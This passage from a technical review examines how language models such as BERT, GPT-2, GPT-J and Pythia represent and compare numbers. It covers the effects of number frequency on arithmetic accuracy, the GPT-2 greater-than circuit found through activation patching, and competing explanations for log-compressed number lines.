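| Financial tweets | 19.9% | 40.5% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Article titles | 20.1% | 56.3% | 55.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

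The new penalty reduced the median error in papers and tweets, where many numerals are measurements or amounts of money. It didn't help with Wikipedia or article titles, which contain many years, dates and scores. Sakamoto and Aizawa attribute the difference to the kind of numeral, since being close is useful for a price but the right year depends on the event.

The median errors need some caution because they apparently leave out correct answers, in which case the two penalties are being compared on different sets of mistakes. If 56.3% of predictions for article titles are exactly right, the median error over all predictions must be zero, yet the published value is above zero.

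Individual errors show how strongly context words influenced BERT. In the Wikipedia passage "As of the census of 2010, there were … people", the hidden number is 516,564. BERT predicted 94.7 with the usual penalty and 10.7 with the new penalty. Sakamoto and Aizawa found that "census" often appeared near percentages in the fine-tuning text, including 94.7 and 10.7. A version of BERT that output a value instead of choosing a numeral predicted 118,523, which has the right number of digits.

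That version, which predicts a value instead of choosing among numerals, was exactly right 4.2% of the time on Wikipedia, compared with 27.4% for ordinary BERT trained on the same data. But only 1.8% of its answers were three or more digits too long or too short, compared with 3.4% of ordinary BERT's.

### Arithmetic with frequent and rare numbers

None of these tests measured how often each number appeared in the model's training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models. These models are autoregressive, like GPT-2, but their training corpus, the Pile, is public. Razeghi and colleagues counted every integer of up to six digits in its 800 GB of English text.

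They asked questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 questions per operation. The prompt included between zero and sixteen worked examples, and they averaged the results over five random choices of examples. They then ranked the first numbers by frequency and calculated the performance gap:

Δ = accuracy for the most frequent 10% − accuracy for the least frequent 10%.

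Some of the other tasks replaced "times" or "plus" with the symbol #, so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Others asked for conversions between units of time. For the conversions, numbers were ranked by how often they appeared within five words of the unit. The table shows some of GPT-J's results.

| Task | Worked examples | Average accuracy | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
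| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 |
| Multiplication, operation inferred | 16 | 11.0% | 39.6 |
| Addition, operation inferred | 16 | 26.2% | 38.5 |
| Hours to minutes | 16 | 42.8% | 80.1 |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7% | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100% | 0 |

GPT-J's multiplication accuracy differed by 77.6 points between the most and least frequent numbers, so it was at least 77.6% for the most frequent and at most 22.4% for the least frequent. The gap rose to 89.9 points when Razeghi and colleagues ranked questions by how often the first number and the correct answer appeared close together. Even the least frequent numbers appeared in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

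Razeghi and colleagues conclude that these models may depend more on patterns in their training text than on general methods of calculation. But they make no causal claim and say other factors could contribute.

The most obvious alternative explanation is difficulty. Frequent numbers below 100 tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 3 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 67. A program that multiplied correctly only when at least one number was 10 or less could show a similar gap, even though frequency had no effect on it. If the ten most frequent first numbers were all 10 or less, it would get every question with them right. With a larger first number, it would be right for only 10 of the 50 second numbers, or 20%. Its gap would be 80 points and its average accuracy just under 30%, close to GPT-J's 77.6 points and 35.9%.

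Difficulty may not fully explain the differences in accuracy. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, though the two numbers are almost the same size. But 24 is even and has many divisors, so its products may be easier to compute, and one pair is too little evidence. A convincing test would compare many numbers of similar size with the same last digit, or change how often a number appears in training.

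### How the gap changes with size and training

*Pythia (2023)*, the paper that introduced the Pythia models, repeated the multiplication test several times during training. At the end of training, with four worked examples, the gap was 8.6 points for the model with 160 million parameters, 12.8 for 1 billion, 66.0 for 2.8 billion and 75.6 for 12 billion. In the largest model, the gap had grown steadily from 13.2 points at the first measurement.

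The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so the frequencies can't explain why the gap differs between them. The small models got most questions wrong whatever the number, so their gap could only be small. The gap also disappears when a model gets everything right, as GPT-J did with decades. A growing gap may therefore just mean that a model has learned the easier part of a task. GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, so a similar test on it would probably show only a small gap, even if frequency had strongly shaped its vectors.

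The same paper includes the kind of experiment that could establish a cause. It repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, and the models' gender stereotypes became weaker on both tests. The method would also work for numerals.

Later models make few errors on the addition test. The largest OLMo 2 model gets 0.05% of additions wrong, and even if all those errors involved the rarest tenth of numbers, its accuracy gap between common and rare numbers would be only half a percentage point. Tests of number skills have become harder as a result. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (Rahman, 2025) includes the game of 24, in which the player combines given numbers to make 24. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the game, scored 73%, and 27% on a harder set, where the difficulty was searching through combinations.

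### Small digits in wrong answers

Frequency could affect which wrong answer a model gives, even if it has little effect on how often the model is wrong. Shao and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained each digit from 0 to 9 equally often. All six open models they tested produced too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 appeared too rarely. The first wrong digits in incorrect answers were skewed even more towards small digits, roughly following Benford's law.

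Shao and colleagues then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1. In a task that asked for roots rounded to the nearest integer, the share of 1s in Mistral's output fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, but its accuracy barely changed from just under 1%. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points. The preference for 1 therefore seems to influence what a model writes when it doesn't know the answer, but to cause few of its errors. They do not claim that digit frequencies in the training text cause the preference, since they did not change that text.

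### When vector length stands in for frequency

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* tested 13 text embedding models on a search task and found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers. Each of 1,000 questions, such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 220 and 180. A model was right if the question's vector was closer to the correct answer's vector than to the wrong answer's.

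Average accuracy was 54%, where chance is 50%. Models built on large autoregressive language models averaged 56%, and encoder models such as RoBERTa averaged 51%. The autoregressive models are also far larger, so the difference may come from size rather than design.

The researchers had no counts of the numbers in the training text, so they used the length of each number's input embedding as a proxy for frequency. Earlier work had found that frequent tokens tend to have shorter vectors. They compared accuracy on the half of the numbers with shorter embeddings and the half with longer ones.

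This is a weak test of frequency. The link between the length of an input embedding and its token's frequency is a tendency across all tokens, and may be much looser among numerals alone. A numeral split into several tokens has no single input embedding to measure. Dividing the numbers into halves also hides differences that would appear between the top and bottom tenths. Most importantly, a score of 51% is close to chance, which leaves almost no room for accuracy to fall on rare numbers. The result therefore doesn't contradict the large gaps in GPT-J's arithmetic accuracy, and arithmetic is a different task.

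The paper's figures don't support its claim, mentioned earlier, that numbers are easier to decode from the encoder models. They are values of adjusted R² for linear probes, which corrects R² for the number of dimensions p and the number of test items n:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

The probes had about 300 test items (n) and at least 384 dimensions (p), so n − p − 1 is negative. Adjusted R² then rises above 1, and a higher value means a worse fit. All 13 published values are above 1. RoBERTa's 1.25 corresponds to an ordinary R² of about 0.61, while the 1.01 of e5-mistral-7b-instruct, an autoregressive model, corresponds to one between 0.81 and 0.94. The probes probably worked better on the autoregressive models, which agrees with the search results.

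## Causal studies: how GPT-2 uses number information

To find out whether the number information in a model's vectors produces its answers, researchers have to change something inside the model and check whether the answers change. Probes and prediction tests cannot show this.

### Activation patching

The standard method is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of a model:

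1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the output of each component.
2. Run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one component's output with the one saved from the first run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. Researchers repeat the third run for every component they want to test. They can also do the reverse, putting an output from the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt to see whether the answer changes.

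The results depend on how researchers alter the prompt. Besides swapping the key token for a similar one, Zhang and Nanda tried adding random noise to the token's vector, which could give very unclear results on the GPT-2 task described below.

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one feed-forward block, for a total of 156 components. The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block transforms the vector at a single position. Researchers number both layers and heads from 0, so head 9.1 is the second head in the tenth layer.

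Changing one component's output also changes the input to every later component that receives it. Path patching changes the output along only one route. For example, feed-forward block 10 affects the final prediction both directly and through block 11. Path patching can alter the direct route while block 11 still receives block 10's original output.

### A war that begins in 1732

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible next token is a two-digit numeral above 32. The sentences vary in the noun, the century (from the 1100s to 1700s) and the last two digits of the start year.

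GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into 17 and 32 but keeps 1700 as a single token, so the model never learns to predict 00 after 17. Hanna and colleagues therefore left out all single-token years, so their results don't show how GPT-2 handles single-token years such as 1987.

They used two scores. If YY is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit numeral y, then

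probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY,

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1).

Suppose that after 1732 a model gives a total of 90% to the numerals 33–99, including 7% to 33, and 6% to the numerals up to 32, including 1% to 31. Its probability difference is 90% − 6% = 84%, and its cutoff sharpness is 7% − 1% = 6%. The sharpness score is meant to detect a model that ignores the start year. A model that always answered 99 would have a perfect probability difference, but its sharpness would be zero for almost every start year.

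GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on probability difference and 6.0% on sharpness, and its most probable answer was always a valid end year. Probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start year, so its output reflects more than a comparison of two numbers, which would treat valid end years such as 33 and 99 alike. Hanna and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned from its training text how long wars and similar events usually last.

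### Isolating the circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model that can do a task without the rest. To find one, Hanna and colleagues made a second version of each sentence with a start year ending in 01, so 1732 became 1701. When a component that normally favours years after 32 receives this version, it favours years after 01, including wrong answers such as 15.

Patching each component's direct route to the final prediction first showed that feed-forward blocks 8 to 11 and head 9.1 mattered most. But a feed-forward block has no access to other positions, and the last token is only 17, so some other component had to bring in the 32. Working backwards from block 11 to block 8 revealed seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 that do this.

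A test of the circuit gave its blocks and heads the real sentence and the rest of the model the 01 version. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score. Swapping the two inputs lowered it to −36.6%, so the model favoured wrong years.

For the 1732 sentence, the computation runs roughly as follows.

1. At the position of the 32, the first four feed-forward blocks and a few heads in layer 0 process its input embedding.
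2. The seven heads copy information about the 32 to the last position. When Hanna and colleagues converted the heads' outputs into scores for every token in the vocabulary, 32 scored highest.
3. Blocks 8 to 11 turn this into a preference for later years.

The four blocks contribute differently. The table shows how much performance fell when Hanna and colleagues altered each block's direct route to the prediction or its routes through later blocks.

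| Block | Years it favours after 1732 | Fall, direct route | Fall, through later blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No general preference for later years | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 33 and above | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 33 and above | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the next 50 years | – | None possible |

Inside block 10, the comparison is spread over many of its 3,072 neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the scores of the possible end years, and the start year changes only the pattern's strength. One neuron therefore can't move the cutoff from 32 to 60, but several together can. For example, one neuron could lower the scores of all years up to 30 whenever the start year is after 30, and another could do the same at 60. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough comparison, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper one.

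Some parts of block 10 also respond to years in ordinary text. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) split GPT-2's feed-forward blocks into small units and ranked them by estimated importance for this task. The top unit in block 10 was most active on Wikipedia passages such as "published in 1758".

### Years in order, with little effect

Hanna and colleagues also looked for a number line, using principal component analysis on sentences with 97 different start years. In the input to block 8, the years lay in order along a curve. The outputs of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, were also in order, but those of head 7.8, which is outside it, were not. The input embeddings already had much of this order, though the years 02 to 09 formed a separate group.

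Performance barely changed when Hanna and colleagues deleted the directions in which the years were ordered, even though this ordering looks like the structure a model would need for comparing years. When they removed all information about the start year that a linear probe could read from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Cacioli later found that in larger models, too, the layers with the most orderly arrangement had little effect on the answer.

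One possible explanation is that the feed-forward blocks work like a lookup table, with a stored list of later years for each start year. Such a table would require the vectors for 32 and 33 to be distinguishable, but not close together or in order. Hanna and colleagues consider this possible but could not confirm it. In any case, we can't assume from the similarity studies that GPT-2 compares numbers by their positions on the line those studies recovered.

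### Where the circuit transfers and misfires

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts. The last column shows how much of GPT-2's behaviour the original circuit reproduced on its own.

| Prompt | GPT-2's answer | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Above 32, correct | 98.8% |
| "The price of that necklace ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | Above 32, correct | 88.9% |
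| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Above 32, correct | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Above 32, wrong | Over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Above 32, wrong | Over 90% |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32, wrong | Other components |

The price example shows that the circuit isn't limited to dates. For the list of years, GPT-2 also used block 7 and two more heads, and adding them raised the figure to 90.3%.

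The mistakes suggest that the circuit's rule is closer to "the next number is larger" than to a comparison that GPT-2 can apply in either direction. Even after short lists of random four-digit numbers, GPT-2 mostly continued with a larger number, and the same circuit was responsible. GPT-2 may have learned this from its training text, since writers usually put the earlier year and the lower price first. Nobody has checked this by counting such phrases in WebText or by changing how often they occur. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

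### How firm is the circuit?

The list of components is approximate. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict tests to the circuit: whether it performs as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminates all trace of the ability, and whether all its connections are necessary. It failed all three, and about half of its connections could be removed without making it less faithful to the model. It still reproduced GPT-2's behaviour more closely than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

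A circuit with a good recovery score may also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples from two unrelated tasks and found one circuit that worked well on both. It consisted mostly of parts from the two tasks' separate circuits. They did not test the year task, but GPT-2 could in principle use different mechanisms for early and late start years. The circuit's heads may not specialise in numbers either, since *Beyond Patching* (2026) found that GPT-2 also uses heads from its greater-than circuit to resolve pronouns.

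The ability survives in DistilGPT-2, a much smaller, six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, found that it gives valid end years a total probability of 75.0%, compared with 85.5% for GPT-2. Its head 4.1 has almost the same attention pattern as GPT-2's head 9.1. They interpret this as the mechanism moving to an earlier layer. A simpler explanation is that DistilGPT-2 started as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2, so head 4.1 may have started as head 9.1.

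### Successor heads

Head 9.1 also helps GPT-2 continue sequences. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "successor head" for an attention head that moves from one item in an ordered series to the next, as from 7 to 8 or from Monday to Tuesday. The test runs a token's embedding through the first feed-forward block and then a single attention head, skipping the rest of the model. The head passes for a token if its output favours the next item over all others in the same series. A successor head passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sets, which include numerals, number words, days, months and letters.

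Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, but not in GPT-2 Large. All GPT-2 sizes were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, so the text alone does not guarantee that a single head will perform this function. In GPT-2 Large, several components may perform it together.

GPT-2 small also needs more than a successor head to continue a sequence. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) tested it on sequences of numerals, number words and months, in prompts that followed patterns such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March". Head 9.1 passed a successor test for 87% of the numerals from 1 to 97. Removing it reduced GPT-2's preference for the right answer by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months. Removing feed-forward block 9 reduced that preference by more than 90%, and the right answer usually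 emerged only after that block. The year task also uses both components, so GPT-2 seems to use some of the same components to find the next number and to find a larger one.

Gould and colleagues studied how these heads work mainly in Pythia-1.4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each vector into a few active features. The most important feature for 13 was usually present in 3, 23, 33 and other numerals ending in 3. They found the same pattern in a version of GPT-2 medium that Stanford researchers had retrained. This pattern fits the period-10 waves in GPT-2 XL's embeddings.

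These last-digit features affect the head's output. In Pythia, Gould and colleagues took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, and the head produced "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed because the head is biased towards larger numbers. The last-digit features don't have this bias, so the head must also use other information about magnitude.

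### No comparable evidence for BERT or RoBERTa

No published study appears to have tested in this way whether BERT or RoBERTa uses information about quantity. The causal studies of "number" in masked models are about grammatical number, the difference between singular and plural. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) erased this difference from BERT's vectors, and BERT became worse at choosing the right verb form. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) also found that BERT uses this information. Causal experiments are therefore possible in masked models, but these two don't test quantity, because 72 and 4500 are both plural.

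*Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (2020) comes closer to studying quantity. It trained a new BERT on text with every number written in scientific notation. Because this changes what the model learns, it doesn't show how the original BERT uses its vectors.

Without a causal test, nobody can tell whether the approximate magnitudes that probes found in BERT's vectors affect its predictions, or whether GPT-2's more orderly number line makes it use magnitude more than BERT does. GPT-2's circuit is not a reliable guide to BERT, because the circuit carries the start year forward to the last position, while BERT can also use the text after a gap. Hanna's sentences would also need changes to test BERT, because its tokenizer doesn't always split a year after its second digit.

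## Do number frequencies explain the compressed number line

Text contains small numbers far more often than large ones, and in the newer models that Cacioli tested, the vectors for small numbers are also more spread out. The difference in frequency may explain the difference in spacing. This hypothesis comes from efficient coding, a theory about the senses. A sense organ can send only a limited range of signals, so it conveys the most information if it uses more of that range for the stimuli it receives most often. Cacioli cites evidence for this from the eyes of flies and the brains of primates. A similar argument might apply to a language model, because small numbers are also more common in the text it learns from.

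### From counts to a scale

Suppose a model places the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in order along a line, and its later layers can distinguish only 100 positions on that line. The position then narrows down which number occurred. If a share q of all occurrences falls at a given position, the positions together convey

H = −Σ q log₂ q

bits of information per number, where the sum runs over the 100 positions. H is largest when all the shares are equal, so that each position covers 1% of the occurrences. A common number then has a position almost to itself, while many rare numbers share one.

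If s(N) is the position of the number N, the length of line that each number gets has to be proportional to its count:

ds/dN ∝ count(N).

When counts fall as 1/N, adding up these lengths gives s(N) ∝ ln N, a logarithmic scale. When they fall as N^(−α), with α below 1, the result is

s(N) ∝ N^(1−α) − 1.

The compression exponent β is therefore 1 − α. If all numbers were equally common, α would be 0 and the line would be evenly spaced. Cacioli measured an α of 0.77 in OpenWebText, which gives a β of 0.23. The table shows how much of a line from 1 to 1,000 lies between 10 and 20, and how much between 100 and 110.

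| Scale | α | 10 to 20 | 100 to 110 | First gap divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| N^0.23 | 0.77 | 7.5% | 1.6% | 4.6 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 10.0% | 1.4% | 7.3 |

The prediction depends on what the code is optimised for. A code that minimised the average squared error, instead of maximising information, would give each number space in proportion to the cube root of its count. β would then be 0.74 for the same α, and the first gap would be only 1.7 times the second.

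Nobody trains a language model for either purpose. The training penalty is a sum over all the tokens in the text, so separating 7 and 8, which are very common, reduces it more than separating 107 and 108. That makes the argument plausible. But separating two numbers reduces the penalty only if the text around them differs, and frequency counts don't show whether it does. A model also has hundreds or thousands of dimensions in which to keep numbers apart, so it isn't obvious that space is limited.

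### Shared contexts instead of counts

A rival explanation starts from the words that numbers appear with. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, developed it for months, years and places. Their theory concerns methods such as word2vec, whose vectors approximately reproduce the following quantity for each pair of words i and j:

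log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities.

The division removes the effect of frequency. Suppose two words make up 0.1% and 0.2% of a text. If they were unrelated, they would form 0.0002% of the pairs of nearby words. If they actually form 0.0006%, the ratio is 3. When the second word becomes twice as common in all its contexts, the expected and actual percentages both double, and the ratio is still 3. So in this theory, a number doesn't get more room just because it is common.

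Karkada and colleagues then assume that the ratio depends only on how far apart two words are on some scale, such as the calendar. They prove that the vectors for months must then form a circle, and those for years an open curve with smaller ripples. Along each of its main directions, the curve traces a wave, and a weighted sum of the slowest waves is close to a straight line, so a linear probe can recover the year. They find these shapes in vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

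When Karkada and colleagues removed the information about months appearing near other months, 1,000-dimensional vectors still put the months in a circle in the right order, so the shapes don't depend on that information. Words such as "ski" and "beach", which also vary with the season, connect the months indirectly. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

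Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as another possible case but did not test plain magnitudes. For magnitudes, the theory gives a log-compressed line if the contexts two numbers share depend on the numbers' ratio, so that 10 and 20 are about as interchangeable as 100 and 200. The line would then be logarithmic however often each number occurred. Such a dependence on ratio is plausible for prices and populations, but the theory does not explain why text would have it.

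A smooth dependence on distance also can't produce the spikes at period 10 that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. Those spikes would require numbers ten apart to share more contexts than numbers nine apart.

Some evidence that joint occurrences matter comes from research on facts that don't involve numbers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, by Merullo, Smith and colleagues, examines when a model encodes a relation linearly, so that, for example, roughly the same linear formula leads from each country to its capital. A linear encoding consistently formed once the two sides of a relation had occurred together at least 1,000 times in the training text of OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and about 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, though it sometimes formed with fewer.

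Merullo and colleagues could also use the quality of these encodings to estimate how often a term had appeared in training, even for a model trained on different text. Their thresholds are for how often pairs of words appear together, which fits the rival account better than counts of single words do. But common words also form more pairs, and the evidence concerns facts such as capital cities, not magnitudes.

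### Years as a test case

The two accounts are hard to tell apart for most numbers, because larger numbers are usually rarer. Years are an exception, because Wikipedia mentions recent years far more often than eighteenth-century ones. Under efficient coding, the years of the 1990s would therefore be represented much farther apart than those of the 1790s. If shared contexts depend only on the time between two years, the spacing should be the same in both decades.

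In the Wikipedia vectors, the years from 1700 to 2020 closely followed the curve that Karkada and colleagues derived by applying the same rule to every year. The pattern had kinks at the two world wars, which the researchers attribute to the large number of articles about those events. This result favours an explanation based on the contexts in which numbers appear over one based on how often they appear, although the researchers did not fit a frequency-based curve for comparison. Years are also not quantities, so the result may not extend to magnitudes.

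Round numbers offer a similar test for quantities. In the British National Corpus, 100 appears 35 times as often as 101, so efficient coding would give it 35 times as much of the number line. The contexts in which 100 appears might also set it apart from its neighbors, but there is no reason to expect them to do so by a factor of 35. None of the compression studies discussed here compared the gaps around round numbers with how often those numbers appear in text. In ALBERT's horseshoe, 100 stood out to one side of the other numbers, so measuring its position along a single line might miss much of the difference.

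### Compression in the way people use number words

Rinaldi and Marelli (2020), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, tried to separate the effect of a number word's contexts from the effect of its frequency. Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of what they are comparing. They used word2vec vectors for "two" to "twenty", trained on 2.8 billion words of English, including Wikipedia and the British National Corpus. They left out "one" because it is often a pronoun.

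The distance between two numbers' vectors (1 minus their cosine) correlated at 0.76 with the difference between the numbers. The correlation was still 0.74 when Rinaldi and Marelli controlled for how often two number words occur in the same sentence, as in "two or three times a week", so the similarity must come mostly from the other words around each number.

They then predicted the ratio of two numbers from several measures:

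| Measures used | Variation in the ratio explained |
|---|---|
| Distance between the vectors and variance of each vector | 79.8% |
| Log frequency of the two words | 76.8% |
| All of these | 84.8% |

The vectors add eight percentage points to what frequency explains, so they contain information beyond frequency. But the two frequencies alone predict the ratio almost as well as the vectors do.

Even the 79.8% may partly reflect frequency. Rinaldi and Marelli found that the variance of a number word's vector rises with the number's magnitude, and took this as a sign that people use larger number words less precisely. But larger number words are also rarer, and frequent words tend to have shorter vectors. Since variance as they define it is nearly a vector's squared length divided by its number of dimensions, frequency could also explain the rise.

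They found the dependence on ratio in nine languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Esperanto. They think it arises because people's approximate sense of quantity shapes how they use number words. If so, a language model could get its compression from the human number line, through the contexts in which people write numbers. Number frequencies would then be another result of human habits, not the cause of the model's geometry. Efficient coding might still explain the human number line. *Toward a unified account of nonsymbolic and symbolic representations of number* (Marelli, 2022) proposes it as the reason people compare number words and groups of dots in similar ways.

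### How strong is the compression?

Testing the predicted β of 0.23 requires a measured value. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured compression in six models, including GPT-2 Large. They used prompts such as "12=12, 97=97, 1003=1003, 15=" and took the hidden state at the last equals sign. They drew the numbers from clusters around successive powers of ten and kept only those that the model then repeated correctly.

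AlQuabeh and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main direction in which the hidden states varied, and averaged the positions of the numbers in each cluster. On an evenly spaced line, each gap between clusters is about ten times the previous one, while on a logarithmic line all the gaps are equal. They use β for the factor by which the gaps grow. This report uses β for the base-10 logarithm of that factor, the compression exponent, so the table gives converted values. A negative exponent means stronger compression than on a logarithmic scale.

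| Model | Order of the numbers (ρ) | β in the main direction | β in a direction fitted to the values | Order of letter strings (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | −0.27 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | −0.08 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

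The order column gives rank correlations, which are 1 when all the numbers are in sequence. Llama 3.1 8B scores only 0.41, so its β has little meaning.

In the main direction, all six models compress the number line more than the predicted β of 0.23 implies. But the result depends heavily on the direction. When AlQuabeh and colleagues searched for a direction that matches the numbers' values, every β rose, and Mistral went from almost logarithmic to slightly beyond even spacing. They prefer the main direction because the other method stretches the line towards the values it is given. This is reasonable, but the main direction accounts for only 31% to 60% of the variation in these hidden states, so a single β can't describe all the information about magnitude that they contain.

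Larger numbers have more digits and often more tokens, so AlQuabeh and colleagues controlled for length by repeating the test with random letter strings of matching token lengths. In Pythia, the letter strings were almost as well ordered as the numbers, and their β was −0.28, nearly the same as the −0.27 for numbers. Length alone could therefore produce Pythia's compressed line. In GPT-2 Large, the letter strings showed almost no order, which makes length a less likely explanation there, although the two results come from different layers.

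Of the tested models, GPT-2 Large is also the best matched to a counted text, because OpenWebText is a reconstruction of GPT-2's training corpus. The count predicts a β of 0.23, but the measured value is −0.24. The mismatch may come from the choice of α. About nine tenths of the numbers in these clusters don't end in 0, and Dorogovtsev and colleagues found an exponent of 1.3 for such numbers on the web. With that exponent as α, the derivation would give a β of −0.3, close to the measured value. The agreement could be a coincidence, but it shows that the theory can appear to fail or succeed depending on which numbers are used to estimate α.

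### Linear encoding of a logarithm

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) reports that a linear formula can recover the logarithm of a number. One would expect this from a log-compressed line, although the paper's title seems to suggest otherwise. Zhu, Dai and Sui trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, using addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. The probes predicted log₂ N instead of N because the values covered such a wide range.

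Cacioli describes Zhu and colleagues' finding as a preference for linear over logarithmic targets, and reconciles it with compression by arguing that a smooth curve looks straight over short distances. That explanation is unnecessary, since Zhu and colleagues used the logarithm throughout. They compared linear probes with small neural networks, and the networks had no clear advantage.

The probes recovered fewer than half the numbers to within 1%. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, they gave almost the same estimate for all numbers with the same number of digits, and the estimates became much more precise in the middle layers. So the compressed line seems to start as little more than a digit count. Number frequencies aren't needed to explain that early compression, because the number of digits in a number roughly tracks its logarithm.

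Zhu and colleagues also found that the encoded values affect Mistral's answers. When they pushed the hidden states in six middle layers towards a larger value, the answer increased in 73% of cases. But in one example, they changed one digit at a time in 5678 + 1234, and the answer always changed by exactly as much as the number containing that digit. Replacing the 6 with a 9, for instance, raised the result from 6,912 to 7,212. Mistral apparently relies on digits as well as approximate magnitude for exact addition.

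### Counts and geometry side by side

Cacioli made the most direct comparison between number frequencies and the geometry of number representations, partly because Razeghi and colleagues had linked number frequency to accuracy. The α of 0.773 comes from 6,046,515 integers in 500,000 documents. The frequencies of these integers' first digits were within one or two percentage points of Benford's law.

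The geometry is the log-compressed arrangement of 26 numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, described earlier. The hidden states came from sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity". Cacioli later added Qwen 2.5 7B, where the logarithmic scale also fitted best in all 14 upper layers. The fit was weaker in Qwen, explaining at most 54% of the variation outside the last layer, compared with up to 88% in Llama. The fit was equally good in a version of Llama without instruction training, so the pattern comes from learning to predict text.

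The best-fitting β was about 0.01 in all three models, far below the 0.23 that the derivation gives. Cacioli considers an α of 0.773 close enough to 1, and writes that any α from 0.5 to 1.5 produces approximately logarithmic compression. But by the derivation above, the gap from 10 to 20 would be 2.7 times the gap from 100 to 110 when α is 0.5, and 20 times when α is 1.5. The models therefore compress larger numbers, as the theory predicts, but the compression is stronger than it predicts.

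Cacioli suggests that models compress numbers more strongly because numbers have to share the vector space with everything else the models represent. A simpler possibility is that the value of 0.01, which is the same in every model, is just the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. The α of 0.773 may also be wrong for the test numbers, because 16 of the 17 from 10 up end in 0, while most of the integers used to estimate α do not. Counts of round numbers fall more slowly, which would raise the predicted β and make the disagreement worse.

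Two controls support the view that the arrangement reflects magnitude. In the first, differences in log magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances that remained after allowing for the number of digits. Digit count explained only 8% to 15% after allowing for log magnitude. The second control, which used the 26 nouns described earlier, is evidence against the idea that the line records frequency. It doesn't test efficient coding, because that theory concerns how much space each number gets on a scale of magnitude, and nouns have no such scale.

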